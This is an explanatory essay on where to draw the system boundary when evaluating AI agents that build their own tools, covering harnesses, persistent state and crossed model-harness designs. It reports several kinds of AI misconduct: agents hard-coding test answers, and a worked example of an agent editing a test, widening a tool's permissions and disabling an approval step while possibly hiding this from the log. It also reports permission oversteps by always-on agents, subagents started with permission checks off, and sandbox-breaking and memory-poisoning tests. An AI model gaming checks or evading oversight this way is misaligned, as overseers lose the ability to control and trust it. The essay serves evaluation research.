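# Where to draw the system boundary when evaluating AI that builds its own tools

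## What agents build for themselves

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, issuing commands and using the results to choose its next action. If it can write software, it can also build tools for itself. It may write a script for the current task, save a tool for later tasks, or rewrite part of the program that runs it. This makes it harder to evaluate what agents can do and how they fail, because a tester who examines a newly installed agent may learn little about the same agent after six months of work, when it has built many tools of its own. Every tester has to set a system boundary, which separates what the evaluation covers from what it treats as surroundings.

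### One task from start to finish

In a sample coding task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent has to fix an application that lets people log in with an empty password. The model is the trained network. It takes in text and produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to open a file or run a command. The model can't carry out these requests itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does. The harness sends the model the bug report and some instructions, receives a request to read the login code, reads the files, adds their contents to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats through edits and test runs until the model submits a fix or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

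An agent is a model together with its harness, and Anthropic says explicitly that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating both. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at one task. When the run ends, a grader checks the result, here by testing whether the application now rejects an empty password.

Harnesses differ a good deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents ("scaffold" is another common word for a harness). Each has a control loop, a set of tool definitions, a way of tracking state, and a policy for what to cut when the conversation gets too long for the model. Seven of the 13 rely mainly on the simple loop just described, while others follow a fixed pipeline or search a tree of candidate fixes. Depending on the agent, the model can call anywhere from zero to 37 tools.

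Now suppose that the agent, partway through, writes a small script that lists every login route in the application. The script disappears if the tester wipes the machine after each run, but if the next run starts on the same disk, the script is still there, along with any notes, changed settings or background processes. Anything that outlasts a run and can affect a later one is persistent state. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that change over time, does not count an agent as evolving if it loses its state at every task boundary, however well it reasons within a task.

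The agent wrote both the script and the repaired login code, but they serve different purposes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes changes to the program under repair from changes to the agent that repairs it. An ordinary coding benchmark grades only the program, and that grade is a poor guide to the quality of changes to the agent. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent can fix a program correctly but save a note that generalizes too far, or fail to fix it but save a sound diagnosis.

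### From a throwaway script to a shared service

Two properties matter most to someone planning an evaluation: how long a thing lasts, and whom it can affect.

| What the agent builds | How long it lasts | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | Until the run ends | The run that wrote it |
| Memory note | Until someone edits or deletes it | Later runs that retrieve it |
| Saved tool or skill | Until someone retires it | Later runs, and any agent with access to the same library |
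| Subagent | Usually until it finishes its assignment, though its written specification may stay | The run that started it, and later runs that reuse the specification |
| Harness change | Until someone reverts it | Every later run in that harness |
| Service | As long as it stays up | Any agent or person that can connect to it |

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that writes throwaway scripts as it works. They started from a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line, and after every step they prompted the model to consider whether a new tool would help. For a bug involving Open Library, a book catalogue whose records come in a specialist format called MARC, the agent wrote `/tmp/marc_analyzer.py`, which prints a MARC record in readable form, and used it to look inside the test files. On a sample of 50 problems, it made an average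 of 3.28 tools per problem. The agent keeps none of them after the task, and Xia and colleagues list saving them as future work.

They also describe the agent as modifying its own scaffold, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats this, but the agent's loop never changes. The tools are ordinary script files that the agent runs from the command line, so in the terms used here they are self-built tools, not changes to the harness.

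Memory notes are already common in commercial products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes about a code repository and lets the user read and edit them. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI holds its proposed notes until the user approves them, and GitHub Copilot attaches a source to each remembered fact and rechecks it before use. Even a note that contains no code, such as "the login tests are unreliable, ignore failures", could spoil every later run that retrieves it.

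A saved tool is code that the agent, or another agent, can call again. A skill for a coding agent is typically a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four components: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. In the paper, a tool is a single operation with no decisions inside. The paper also distinguishes skills from plans, which are used once, and from memories, which record what happened rather than how to act. One of its examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager sets itself increasingly difficult tasks, and when it succeeds at a new one, the solution becomes a candidate for its library of skills, which it stores as code.

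Some agents start other agents. Rombaut found that coding harnesses are beginning to offer delegation as a tool the model can call, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, does this. A subagent may be gone within minutes, but its specification can be kept. Prime Agent, from the company Prime Intellect, treats subagent specifications as editable state, with a revision history and a way to roll back.

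*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of agents changing their own harness. The system begins with one coding agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent studies logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long conversations and a form of peer review. Xia and colleagues put the cost of one such search at about $22,000.

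Zhang and colleagues used frozen models and did not let the agents change the outer search, which selects parents and maintains the archive. So even here, a tester could point to parts that the agent had not changed. But the changes it did make were bound to have wide effects, because a new rule about when to stop affects every task that passes through the harness, whereas a misleading note affects only the tasks in which the agent retrieves it.

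Good examples of services are harder to find. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It follows Alita, an agent framework from the same year, in wrapping self-built tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside software. Any agent that supports the protocol could in principle use these tools. In the paper's experiments, however, the tools were wrapped for reuse in future tasks, not to provide a service that other agents would regularly use. Building an MCP server is no obstacle, since Anthropic uses that task as its example of a coding evaluation.

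### The notation

Researchers call agents that change themselves in these ways "self-evolving", and they share a compact notation. Shao and colleagues write the agent's changeable parts as

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

where M is the model, mem the memory, T the set of tools and W the workflow, meaning the order of steps and the division of labour among agents. A task produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions, and some feedback r, such as a test result or the agent's own critique. An update function f then produces the next version of the agent:

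θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

In the login example, the task doesn't change M or W. T gains the route-listing script if the agent saves it, and mem may gain a note about where the bug was. The designer tries to choose the f that maximizes the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks. Usually u measures task performance, and it accounts for safety only if someone includes safety in its definition.

The formulation builds on *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) still used the four-part division in November 2026. Papers define the parts differently. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) widen memory to include system prompts, worked examples and user profiles. Zhou and colleagues use three parts: assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture, and model parameters. The four-part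 version has no separate letter for the harness. The harness's loop belongs to W, its built-in tools to T, and its prompts to whichever part each paper assigns them.

The notation is useful for experiments because it shows which parts of the agent were held fixed. The *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) describes an agent whose state after t queries is (W₀, C₀, Tₜ), meaning that the workflow and context stay fixed and only the tools change. If the model also stays the same, any change in performance over time must come from the tools or from chance.

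It also simplifies in two ways. First, an agent can make updates before a task ends, as it did with the MARC script. Zhou and colleagues therefore count rounds of adaptation instead of tasks, and they distinguish between when an agent observes something, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it. Second, f is not always outside the agent. Lin and colleagues note that parts of f can belong to θ. For example, an agent that can edit the code controlling which tools it saves can change how its later updates are made.

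Definitions of "self-evolving" tend to be narrower than an evaluator needs. Lin and colleagues require that some measure of success steer the changes, that the changes persist across sessions, and that the agent make them without approval at each step. This rules out a memory that stores every conversation, because no measure of success steers it. Zhou and colleagues add that the changes must demonstrably improve later work. These definitions are reasonable for marking out a research field, but they exclude unsteered memories that still shape later runs and saved tools that remain on disk even though they make the agent worse.

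### Four operations on a tool library

Lin and colleagues divide the life cycle of a tool library into four operations: creating, selecting, refining and reusing tools. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse in Multimodal Reasoning* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents UCT, a system that performs all four on questions in mathematics, science and image understanding.

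When UCT needs a tool, it starts with selection, searching both its built-in tools and those it has made. If it finds one of its own, it reuses the tool and logs the result. If the search fails, it writes a "build ticket" that summarizes the problem and what the tool must do. Creation then happens in a separate loop, which keeps the clutter out of the original task. The model writes the tool and a test script in a single pass. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, runs the tests, and a second model reviews the code. The loop repeats until the tool passes both checks. UCT then stores the tool with instructions, its software dependencies and its test results.

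The model does some refinement inside that loop, fixing test failures and problems the reviewer raises. The rest happens offline, between tasks. UCT merges similar tools, removes duplicates and drops those that it rarely uses or that often fail.

Even this careful arrangement has weak points. The same model writes the tool and its tests, so one misunderstanding can affect both, leaving the reviewer as the only check. The pruning rule is based on usage and failure, so it would keep a frequently used tool that reliably does something it should not. Many systems do less. Zhou and colleagues tabulate 30 methods for building up memory, skills, tools or context. All 30 add items, but the researchers could confirm removal in only eight.

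### From Voyager to the agents of 2026

Tool-making agents date back to at least 2023, when Voyager began collecting skills in Minecraft, and CREATOR and CRAFT had language models write tools for the problems they were given. Shen and colleagues say both CREATOR and CRAFT made tools once and did not keep them, but Lin and colleagues list CREATOR among agents whose changes persist. By 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine was editing its own harness, Alita was packaging its tools for reuse, and Live-SWE-agent was making tools during real software repairs, though it discarded them afterwards. Yunjue Agent followed in January 2026, starting with no tools and adding them query by query. Zhou and colleagues collected 108 methods, of which two date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, up to partway through the third quarter. The collection is curated, so these counts are only a rough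 indication of growth. Zhou and colleagues also list 14 products that retain something from earlier work. Three of these change the harness, though one is counted partly because of announced features. None of the 14 publicly documents updating its model from a user's repository, so commercial products seem to change mostly what surrounds the model.

### An invented example: the pipeline agent

Whether self-built tools make an agent more capable, or less safe, depends on details that published systems rarely show together, so this example uses a hypothetical agent. It maintains a company's data pipelines, the programs that collect records from shops and suppliers each night, clean them and load them into a central database. Over 200 tasks, it has saved 40 tools. It can start up to eight subagents when a job splits into parts, and it shares a package store, a library of installable code, with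 the company's other agents.

One of the 40 tools reads dates in supplier files. The pipeline agent first wrote it as a throwaway script, after a supplier switched from month-first to day-first dates. When the same problem came up twice more, the agent saved the script as a tool and then put it in the package store. An agent that prepares the finance department's reports found it there and now uses it. Nobody has changed the pipeline agent's model since the company installed it, so M₂₀₀ = M₀, but T₂₀₀ has 40 tools that T₀ lacked.

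## Choosing what counts as the system under test

An evaluator could put exam questions to the pipeline agent's model, run a freshly installed copy of the agent on sample jobs, or test a copy of the whole setup as it stands after 200 tasks, including its 40 tools and the shared package store. These tests support different conclusions, so the evaluator has to decide what they want to claim before choosing a boundary.

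### Four claims and the boundaries they need

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish three reasons for testing: to check that a change broke nothing, to rank systems for people choosing between them, and to measure a broad ability such as reasoning. They attribute much of the confusion about benchmarks to people treating these as interchangeable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, find a similar confusion in how readers interpret an agent's benchmark score: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as a fact about an agent they might deploy. They argue that only the last interpretation is well defined, because the model and the harness produced the score together.

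The score can be written as B(M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness. For an agent that builds its own tools, the score also depends on S, the persistent state the agent starts with. Four common claims differ in which of these terms stay fixed.

Claiming that model A is better than model B requires comparing B(A, H, S) with B(B, H, S). The boundary goes around the model alone, and the harness and starting state must be the same for both models. If the company wants to know whether a new model would suit the pipeline agent better, both candidates should start with an empty tool library. Giving the new model the 40 tools that the old model wrote would measure how well it works with another model's tools. Even a fair comparison ranks the models only for that harness, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out.

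A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI can do something that could cause severe harm. It often has to support the claim that no one could get the model to do X, which means that B(M, H, S) stays below some level for every harness and starting state that a determined person could supply. A single success refutes this claim, but failures support it only to the extent that the tester searched well for a success. Evaluators call this search elicitation, and it involves trying to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or computing budget. The boundary includes anything the agent could build along the way and excludes any safeguard that an attacker could remove.

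The claim "This deployed product is safe" concerns one harness, with its safeguards and permission rules in place, but it covers every state the product will reach in use as S changes. A model can do badly on the previous claim and well on this one. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how readily its models attack infrastructure outside their task. The production harness and system prompt could cut the rate more than 100-fold compared with a research setup. This figure comes from one test by one developer, and Gertler and colleagues warn against generalizing it. Still, an evaluator who tested only the research setup could have badly misjudged the product, while testing only the product would have revealed little about the model without its protections.

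To test the claim "this sandbox will hold", the tester treats the sandbox as the system under test and uses the agent to attack it. The tester wants the strongest agent available and a list of everything that crosses the sandbox's boundary, such as network connections, shared folders and package stores. A test can easily cover too small a piece. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model attacks software resembling parts of the company's internal systems. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, including four of the five runtimes (programs that execute code) and one of the three proxies that filter outgoing traffic. OpenAI notes that its runtimes sit inside further layers, including hardened virtual machines. The result therefore shows which parts need work, but not whether an agent could get through all the layers in one run.

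### Five candidate boundaries

| What the boundary takes in | What a test can reveal | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Knowledge and reasoning in single answers | Anything that takes many steps | Little, and others can repeat it easily |
| A fixed harness as well | Whether the agent can carry a task through | What the same model would do in another harness | Computing time and a full description of the harness |
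| Tools built during the run as well | How the agent copes when its supplied tools fall short | Effects of anything it would save for later | A sandbox for unreviewed code, and logs of what the agent built |
| Persistent state as well | Learning, and errors that build up over many tasks | Effects on other agents, and from them | Long sequences of tasks, each repeated from the same start |
| Subagents and shared services as well | Failures of delegation, and bad tools spreading between agents | Whatever lies beyond the services included | Far more computing time, and copies of shared systems |

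Even the narrowest boundary doesn't fully isolate the model. El Filali and Bedar point out that prompt format and token spacing can shift a model's score a good deal, so some surrounding software affects even a multiple-choice test. Sometimes it is also unclear which model gave the answer. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that when Anthropic's safety filter flagged a prompt meant for Fable 5 in Claude Code, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the harness recorded the switch in a separate log. Through Anthropic's API, the same flag produced a refusal, which evaluators could either score as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8. In a ranking of models, Opus's answers don't belong in Fable's score, but they do count for a company deciding whether to buy Claude Code, because its staff would receive them.

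When the system under test includes tools the AI builds during the run, the sandbox's rules partly determine what the test measures. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI tested Astra on a version that blocks package installation during a run and keeps the environment offline. These restrictions are justified because they make cheating and escape harder, but they also prevent Astra from installing a specialized debugging library, as a real attacker could. The score is therefore better evidence for ranking models than for claims about what Astra could never do.

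Evaluators also have to decide what stored state to carry into a test, and their choices vary by product. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests whether malicious instructions planted in one session can do harm in a later one. For OpenClaw, an AI agent system, it restores selected memory files into a fresh workspace and turns off memory search. For Claude Code, it keeps the product's stored state and opens a new conversation. "With memory" therefore means selected files for OpenClaw and everything the product stored for Claude Code. Leaving memory out would distort many results. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models, and every combination with memory beat the same harness without it. However, adding a separate memory system to a harness's own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

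The largest statistical drawback of including persistent state, and the largest drawback overall, is that results from successive tasks are no longer independent. If the pipeline agent saves a faulty tool at task 12, the fault can affect the 188 tasks that follow, so a run of 200 tasks is in some respects a single result. An evaluator who cares about long-term effects has to start many copies from the same state and let each build up its own history. Even if 30 histories show no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost one history in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level.

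Evaluators do not have to widen the boundary in the order the table lists. For example, a capability test may allow dozens of subagents but still start with an empty disk.

### Should the model, the agent or the strongest possible agent be the unit?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) presents a choice between evaluating the complete system as deployed and isolating the model's contribution to its performance. This choice determines what counts as error. Someone ranking models would treat a difference caused by the harness as noise, but a buyer would count it because the harness is part of what they are buying.

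One practical argument for keeping the model as the unit is that products update their harnesses all the time, so a score from inside one may be impossible to reproduce a month later. *Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore runs 14 models in one minimal harness, with no prompts or retry rules written for any particular model. Such a harness could suit some models better than others, but this one accepted 96.7% of all tool calls, and no family of models led on every measure. Many products also share a model, so a finding about it can be useful to people who use different harnesses.

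That evidence makes gross unfairness unlikely, but it can't show that the ranking would hold under a different harness. In *SCLATE*, a different model came first under each of three harnesses. A constant harness is the right choice for comparing models, provided the evaluator names it whenever reporting the ranking.

In the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that the proper unit to evaluate is the agent in its environment. Their central point is that two agents may have the same success rate but differ in something that matters, such as robustness. In one of their examples, two agents each submit a bug fix that passes all the tests, but one has hard-coded answers for the failing cases while the other has repaired the underlying fault. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to examine the agents' actions or change the environment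 and see what happens.

The argument is stronger for agents that save their tools. Suppose two copies of the pipeline agent meet a supplier file with unreadable dates. One repairs the date reader, and the other writes a tool that drops any row it can't read. Both loads finish without an error. If both copies save their tools, the second will keep losing records every night.

Benchmarking whole systems is more realistic but somewhat less precise. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which has agents build climate models, compares complete systems because the harness shapes how a model works over a long run. The runs are so long that each of the twelve systems gets only one, so the scores describe the climate models those runs produced. Another run of the same system might do better or worse. Cherep and colleagues consider competitive benchmarks effective when the score captures the property of interest.

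A third position is that evaluators should test the strongest agent that someone could build from the model. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Working at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, they built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and surviving without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that this did not set an upper limit on the danger from the models, since other people could train them further, write better harnesses or give them custom tools. When an agent refused a task, a person changed the refusal to agreement and let the agent continue, because the researchers wanted to measure its ability regardless of its willingness.

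Because agents can now write many such tools themselves, a tester who allows time, a compiler and an internet connection gets some elicitation without extra work. If the tester forbids all three, the test may measure something much weaker than what an attacker would have. But no finite search covers every possible harness, and Cherep and colleagues draw from animal research the lesson that failing to detect an ability does not prove its absence. Testers also learn little about ordinary use from the best attack anyone can build.

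Each position is right for a different kind of claim. Comparisons require a constant harness, claims about a product require testing the agent in its surroundings, and claims that a system can't do something require a serious search for the strongest agent. People still disagree about how to divide a limited testing budget among these, and about when a result for a model can replace a test of a product.

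### Where to stop

A reasonable objection to a wide boundary is that it has no natural end. The pipeline agent shares the package store with the finance department's agent, managers act on the finance reports, and suppliers respond to the managers. If everything connected to the agent belongs to the system, no one will finish an evaluation.

The claim being evaluated determines where to stop extending the boundary. A component just outside the boundary stays out if no realistic change in it could reverse the verdict on that claim. Otherwise, the evaluator can include the component, hold it fixed and limit the claim accordingly, or assume the worst about it.

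If the claim is that the pipeline agent won't corrupt company data, the evaluator can include malformed and malicious files in the test, since a supplier could send one, without modeling the supplier's business. The package store belongs inside the boundary because the agent both publishes code there and installs code from it. The finance agent belongs inside only to the extent that it calls the shared date tool, since a wrong date there would be corruption that the pipeline agent caused. If the question were which of two models is better, both the store and the finance agent could stay out.

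If an agent builds its own tools, some of the components that matter will not exist yet when the evaluator draws the boundary. The evaluator therefore needs to list the places where the agent can write and whatever reads from them, as well as the existing tools. Tracing those paths shows where future tools could have effects, even though nobody knows what the tools will be. The boundary still depends on someone's judgement of which changes are realistic, and writing that judgement down lets others challenge it.

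### Two older ways to draw the line

US federal agencies have long had to decide where one computer system ends and the next begins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the procedure in Special Publication 800-37, its guide to managing security and privacy risk. Before an agency runs a system, a senior official has to accept the risk of operating it. The authorization boundary includes every component that this official authorizes and excludes connected systems that have their own authorization. The agency has to list the hardware and software inside the boundary, the kinds of information the system handles, its connections to other systems, and its security controls.

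The exclusion keeps the boundary finite by leaving out any neighbouring system that someone else is responsible for. It would apply to the package store if the store had an owner at the company who took responsibility for its contents.

NIST expects systems to change. The last step in its procedure is continuous monitoring, and agencies have to assess how changes affect security. But the procedure works best when only people can change the system. The pipeline agent can save a new tool at any time without a request or an approval, leaving the inventory out of date.

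Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, is stricter about identifying what is tested. The vendor or another sponsor writes a Security Target, which defines the Target of Evaluation by its exact version, its hardware, software and manuals, and its security functions. The Target of Evaluation can be smaller than the product, for example a database without the program that people use to access it. The Security Target must also list the threats the product should resist and any assumptions about its surroundings, such as trustworthy administrators. The certificate covers only the configuration that the laboratory evaluated.

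All this assumes that a version number identifies the product, but the pipeline agent could have gone from no self-built tools to 40 since installation while keeping the same version number. Common Criteria also distinguishes the people who develop a product from those who administer and use it. The pipeline agent both develops part of its own code and administers itself whenever it changes its settings.

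Evaluators can still borrow from both practices by naming an owner for each excluded system and stating their assumptions about the surroundings. They also have to list what the system under test may change about itself.

### What developers disclose

Two system cards (developers' reports on testing a new model) from September 2026 show how much developers currently disclose. OpenAI is most specific about the tests in which Astra attacked a browser and an operating system under expert supervision. The model ran in the standard harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could intervene for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to break a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. From this, a reader can reconstruct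 most of the boundary: the model, the harness, the delegation and the time. But OpenAI withholds detailed configurations and attack methods for security reasons, so outsiders can't see which tools Astra built.

Other tests in the card have different kinds of budgets. For ExploitGym, OpenAI limited tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) but not hours. Astra had five hours and one graphics processor in a test of whether it could improve small language models.

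Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI added to the card later that month, bring persistent state into the system under test. Each dot has its own cloud computer and often delegates work to subagents. To see whether dots keep to their permissions as work accumulates, OpenAI gave them an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final one, all in the same environment, and changed their permissions during the sequence. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five related tasks and 19.7% with ten. There were no severe breaches. Length alone would explain part of the increase, since twelve tasks offer more chances to overstep than seven. If oversteps were counted across the whole sequence, a constant risk per task would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The rest may be chance, or the risk may grow as the environment fills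 up. Either way, a test that reset the environment after every task could not have found the trend.

OpenAI also tested Astra on simulated office work in both the Codex and dots harnesses and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour, at 0.84% for dots. The two setups had different rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

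Dots inherit the model's dangerous-capability ratings, which are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and the appendix on dots refers readers to the model's tests. The stopping rule supports this decision for cybersecurity, because Critical is the highest rating and no further test could raise it. Biology is less clear, because there is a level above High, and an agent that keeps its own computer for months could collect tools that it had no chance to build in a short test. This risk may be small, but the model's tests do not establish that.

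Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is open about a different part of the boundary, the safeguards that block requests. The two models have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable blocks more requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic matches the boundary to the claim by testing Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to measure what ordinary users will experience, and it labels the results accordingly. The card also reports that Anthropic, while monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos, found very rare cases of the model starting subagents with their permission checks turned off. A test of the model alone would have missed these cases.

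### A boundary statement for the pipeline agent

A boundary statement is a written list of what an evaluation included, excluded and held fixed. Gertler and colleagues offer a good starting point for writing one. They divide a harness into eight components, including memory, tools, sandboxing and permissions. They then ask for five records: what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, the important changes during the run, and the state at the end.

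Gertler and colleagues use an example to show why the middle of the run matters. An agent first edits a test so that the test accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might not look alarming on its own, but together they remove much of the control over the agent. A description of the starting configuration would include none of these changes. Gertler and colleagues also want the record of changes to be kept where the agent can't write and checked against independent observation, since an agent that can disable an approval step may also be able to keep that change out of the log.

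The following statement, like the agent, is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over its next 50 tasks, the deployed agent has less than a 10% chance of corrupting the central database, sending supplier records outside the company, or causing the finance agent to do either |
| Model | The version in use since installation, with the same settings as in production |
| Harness | The production release, including its prompts, permission rules and approval steps |
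| Self-built tools | All 40, copied on the night after task 200, with a digital fingerprint of each |
| Other persistent state | Memory notes, settings and scheduled jobs, copied the same night |
| Subagents | Up to eight at a time, with production permissions |
| Shared services | A full copy of the package store, and the finance agent for those reports that call the date tool |
| May change during the test | Tools, notes, settings, scheduled jobs, subagent specifications and the agent's own packages in the store |
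| Held fixed | The model, the harness code, the permission rules and other agents' packages |
| Excluded | Suppliers' systems, which the test assumes may send malformed or malicious files; the database software, for which the database team answers; all other company agents, for which the platform team answers |
| Budget | 30 separate histories of 50 tasks, all from the same starting copy, with production limits on time and spending per task |
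| Records | The full state at the start and end of each history, and a log of every change to tools, settings and permissions, stored out of the agent's reach |
| Claims not supported | What the model could do in someone else's harness, and whether the sandbox would stop a determined attacker |

The budget sets the 10% in the claim, since 30 histories without a failure would support that figure, while five could not rule out a failure rate of about 45%. The weakest entry holds other agents' packages fixed, because in production another agent could publish a harmful package at any time. The evaluator could test this by planting a harmful package in the copied store and checking whether the pipeline agent installs it.

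## Measuring how much of a score comes from the harness

Suppose the company that owns the pipeline agent tests two new models in its existing harness, and one scores eight points higher. That model may be better in general, may only suit this harness or these tasks, or may have been lucky. The company can't tell which from one score per model, so it has to vary the harness as well as the model.

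### Crossing models with harnesses

In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) crossed five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks. This table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks each of two models solved in OpenHands and in PI, a leaner harness.

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
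| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a crossed evaluation on medical tasks, gives a simple method for splitting up such a table. The model effect is a model's average minus the overall average of 31, which is −3.5 tasks for Claude and +3.5 for GPT. The harness effect, calculated the same way, is +2.5 for OpenHands and −2.5 for PI. If nothing else mattered, Claude would solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36, and the extra six are the interaction, which is how well this model suits this harness beyond what their averages predict. Every cell in the table is six tasks above or below its prediction, so the interaction is larger here than the model effect or the harness effect.

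Part of the explanation is that PI puts no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT needs less help because it sets its own limits on most commands.

Chance also affects scores, and testers can measure its effect only by repeating runs. Li and colleagues scored one run per task. If the 63 tasks are treated as a random sample, Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is small enough to be luck. The 24-task swing between the two harnesses is about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so luck explains it much less well, although it is also the largest swing this pair of models showed on the benchmark. GPT also led in the other two harnesses, by 11 and 8 tasks. The harness clearly changed the size of the gap, but it remains uncertain whether Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

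The number of reversals, or pairs of models that swap places between harnesses, is a crude summary because it gives Claude's doubtful five-task lead the same weight as GPT's lead of 19. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting it along with the size of the interaction.

### How much harnesses usually matter

Most harness effects are smaller than the one in the table. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another.

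Much of the ordinary gap came from a few weak harnesses. One of them, Nanobot, was the worst choice for six of the ten models. Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models helps. They chose a harness for each model using one set of tasks, then compared those choices with a single shared harness on other tasks. Average scores changed by at most 0.14 points, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. So avoiding weak harnesses achieves most of the possible gain in average score, but matching matters more when tasks must be completed in full.

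*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that the model matters more than the harness. Across eight models and 54 benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. But the models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the tiny GPT-5-nano, and any such ratio depends on which models are compared. A buyer choosing between two leading models faces a much smaller gap, which a harness could easily reverse. The design was also only partly crossed. Each model ran in one shared harness and in its own vendor's, so the study did not test Claude in OpenAI's Codex, for example. Averaging over many benchmarks can also hide interactions, because, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes, opposite effects on different benchmarks can cancel out.

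*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Five models attempted 139 of these questions in three harnesses, with three attempts at each. The simplest harness used ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting.

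Claude Opus 4.7 had the widest gap between harnesses. On the harder questions it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. GPT-5.5's score varied by only six points. Starace predicted before collecting any data that stronger models would depend less on the harness. That was wrong on the harder questions, since Opus was the strongest of the three Anthropic models and depended on the harness most.

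The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other harnesses, with an interactive browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two harnesses that shared a set of tools raised Opus's score over ReAct by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain as much of the gap as the way each harness organized the work.

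*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, found interactions of the same kind. It included 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. Costs differed far more than scores. Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, for results two percentage points apart. Both the model and the harness changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the saving.

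### How many harnesses a ranking needs

A tester with a fixed budget can use generalizability theory to choose between adding tasks and adding harnesses. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. The tester estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, then predicts how reliable a different design would be. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models, it is the squared correlation between their measured scores and the scores they would get if averaged over every harness and task of the same kind.

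For h harnesses and t tasks, with every model attempting every task in every harness, the formula is

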